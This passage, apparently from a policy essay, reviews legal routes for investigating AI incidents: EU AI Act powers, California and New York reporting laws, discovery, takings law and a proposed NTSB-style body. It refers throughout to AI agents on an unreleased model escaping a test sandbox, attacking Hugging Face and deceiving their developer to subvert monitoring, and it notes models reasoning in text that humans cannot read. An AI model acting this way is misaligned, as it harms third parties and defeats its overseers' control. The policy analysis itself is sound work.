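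If a case could lead to a fine, the implementing regulation adds rules for the documents in the Commission's file. The Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe what it has removed. If the Commission decides that disclosure matters more than a secret, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosure.

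This resembles the American rules for air accident evidence, but the two systems have different aims. The Commission investigates whether a provider has broken the law, and the regulation does not require it to publish an account of what caused an incident. It can also fine the company it is questioning. In competition cases, EU courts have held that a company must supply facts and documents but need not give answers that admit an infringement. An AI developer would probably claim the same protection. Its staff would also have less reason to volunteer a suspicion to the Commission than to an investigator who could not punish anyone.

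### Does the Act cover internal tests?

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The duties had by then applied to new general-purpose models for a year. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice", with compulsory powers for cases where talks are not enough.

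But the Act may not cover the incidents that made these powers seem urgent. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased research model in an internal test. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued such testing is therefore outside the Commission's powers.

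The Commission has two reasonable replies. The first is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A dangerous test could be evidence that the provider assesses those risks badly. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter have outlined a similar theory. The second is that the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it can't say that Sol had not reached the market.

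Neither reply clearly covers the research model, which is the one investigators most need to run. If the courts read the exemption broadly, a developer could switch off a model's safeguards, test it on machines connected to the real world and have no obligations to the Commission until it sold the model. That would be a serious gap in the law, which legislators would have to close.

The Commission has moved slowly towards a test case. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. According to Constantin, citing earlier reporting by Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission's scientific panel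 held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers, including asking for access to a model, before it opens formal proceedings. If the Act applies, officials could already require OpenAI to run the relevant models for their experts, though there is no public sign that they have.

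### What American states ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The report is exempt from the state's public-records law.

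New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and requires developers to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. All three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, tested that definition on the attack on Hugging Face a few days after OpenAI disclosed it.

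Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The attack did none of that. The fourth category requires no injury, but an incident has to meet three conditions:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
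- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet the first two conditions. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered the third the hardest to meet, because data theft is a long way from mass injury. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack.

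Wijk and colleagues later found deception in the transcripts, which makes the first condition much easier to satisfy, but they did not have the full evidence until mid-August. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August. The developer has to decide whether an incident qualifies before anyone has done the investigation needed to settle the question.

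A report would not have replaced that investigation either. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained more than SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a short summary would leave open, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. They recommend lowering the reporting threshold, covering models that the public can't use, and giving officials power to investigate.

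To keep the cost down, they suggest a brief notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. These reports could reveal trends, but an investigator can't request the transcripts of an anonymous incident, so anonymity should be limited to minor cases.

### What courts can preserve and extract

An American company must preserve relevant evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under the federal rules, if it loses electronic records through carelessness and can't replace them, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, require proof that it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

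This duty would probably not have started soon enough after OpenAI's earliest warnings. OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board on 6 July, before the agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could argue that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. It could no longer argue this by 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in. Aviation's duty to preserve evidence is clearer because it starts with the event itself.

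The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows how much a court can make a developer keep. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The order stayed in force until late September and affected huge numbers of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. An incident law could avoid that by requiring a developer to save only the records of the agents involved, from several weeks before the incident to several weeks after it.

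In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that nearly all the others were unrelated to the case. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He rejected the argument that Wang had to choose the least burdensome form of discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial). Courts weigh relevance, burden and privacy, but a litigant can get far more evidence than the minimum needed to answer its question.

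California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case could cover the subjects that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded. State lawyers can ask for the alerts of June and July, the messages of the staff who assessed them and the training records, and can question employees under oath. But they will look for evidence that OpenAI broke the law. Much of what they obtain may stay under a protective order, and a settlement could end the case before the public learns what the agents' training had taught them.

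### When disclosing a secret requires compensation

Developers can also invoke the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had to send research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get permission to sell its pesticides. The company objected when a new law let the EPA publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

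The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto sent each set of data.

| When Monsanto sent the data | What the law then promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, and the company could claim compensation |
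| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with advance notice that the EPA could use the data and disclose health and safety findings | No, because the company knew the terms and wanted permission to sell |

Even for the middle period, the Court did not block the law. Monsanto's remedy was to claim money afterwards.

A law on AI incidents should therefore state from the start what investigators may publish. If it promised complete secrecy and legislators later changed their minds, developers could demand payment for secrets they had handed over in the meantime. The public would lose nothing if the law promised to protect the weights permanently, but a promise to protect every detail of training could prevent investigators from explaining what caused an incident.

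But advance notice may not be enough. Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticides in return for its data, whereas an American developer needs no licence to train or sell a model. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. A law that forced developers to publish their training methods would face a serious legal challenge. Confidential inspection is much safer legally, particularly if the investigator publishes a secret only when nobody could understand the cause of the incident without it.

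### A federal investigator

Arnold and Llerena took their argument further in a September Guardian article, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, which called on Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB. It would have the power to compel documents and testimony, and staff able to examine the systems involved. It could also work with outside experts such as METR. It would investigate only when clear triggers were met, and only the incident itself. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, had already recommended an independent board to find the root causes of significant incidents.

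The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to investigate. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues for an examination of systemic failures that would lead to meaningful regulation. Congress could start sooner than a new agency, which would first have to be created, and its committees can issue subpoenas. So far they have mostly requested information without compelling it. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that 29 representatives had written to OpenAI to ask how it monitors agents during tests. A committee can establish what executives knew, but it is poorly equipped to rerun a model several hundred times.

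According to Liu, witnesses at the Senate hearing of 30 September concentrated on preventing incidents and making companies pay for damage. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout development and said that humans must remain able to inspect models' reasoning. When a senator asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form humans could no longer clearly interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in partly non-English text that they couldn't fully understand. If this becomes common, a legal right to transcripts will lose much of its value, so a statute should also guarantee the right to run the model.

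Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said existing negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection law might apply, but that using it would produce confusing case law. He asked legislators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability would give developers a stronger reason to prevent accidents. It would also let a court award damages without finding out why the model acted as it did, so it can't replace an investigation.

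### Cost and scarce expertise

Cost is the weakest objection to creating an agency. The NTSB, with about 400 employees, costs roughly $140 million a year. A specialist body of 40 people at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $20 million a year, plus computing. Developers would have to store more logs and spend staff time answering investigators, but clear triggers would limit the number of full investigations.

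Finding the 40 people would be harder. The European unit that uses the Commission's new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Developers pay more than governments, and an investigator who can recognise a fault in a training run could earn a great deal working for a developer to prevent such faults.

Outside experts could help, but strict independence rules may exclude the best of them. Under the EU's implementing regulation, the Commission must consider shared resources and any contracts an expert has had, over at least the previous 12 months, with any provider, including the one under investigation. METR could have difficulty with both tests because it has agreements with several developers and uses computing they provide for free. Such links do not automatically disqualify an expert, and leaving the decision to the Commission is sensible, provided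 that it discloses the links and that someone without them leads the investigation.

In *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, Fox-Sowell describes an Aspen Institute framework for American states to investigate AI incidents. States can act without waiting for Congress, and a state investigator could deal well with an automated benefits system that wrongly cuts off payments. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government is better placed to handle an attack by an unreleased model, because states often lack the resources and expertise. State governments would also compete for the same few specialists. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. These laws protect secrets but can keep warnings from people who could act on them.

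### Should governments have this access?

An incident investigator may need to run a powerful model with its hacking filters off. Officials could misuse that access, or an intelligence agency could ask to borrow it. A foreign government could also demand the same access from an American developer, citing safety.

These are good reasons to limit access, and most of the limits are available already. Investigators can work on the developer's machines, on simulated targets and for a fixed period, without receiving the weights. The statute should require a record of every query and forbid investigators to pass their access to police, military or intelligence agencies. Europe's power to switch off the provider's logging keeps the provider from learning what the investigator suspects, but it is risky because it removes one way to detect misuse. A separate body could keep the log, sealed from both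 the provider and the investigator unless somebody alleged abuse.

### Criminal and civil cases

A compulsory investigation is likely to overlap with other cases. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, several attorneys general expressed interest, and OpenAI now faces lawsuits from California and an advocacy group.

Under American law, a company cannot refuse to hand over documents because they might incriminate it. Its engineers can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, which matters because the evidence of some causes exists only in their memories. Congress could let the investigator grant limited immunity, so that prosecutors could not use an engineer's compelled statements or evidence derived from them. Prosecutors would dislike this because they would have to prove that their evidence came from somewhere else. The investigator should therefore have to consult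 them before granting immunity, and should grant it only when documents and reruns leave the cause uncertain.

Ohm pointed out that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when an agent acted on its own. Prosecutions for what agents do may therefore be uncommon, and prosecutors would give up less by granting immunity than they do in a fraud case. If investigators find signs that a person deliberately caused harm or destroyed evidence, they should hand the criminal questions to a separate team. The safety investigation should continue while the case awaits trial, because other developers may be using the same training methods.
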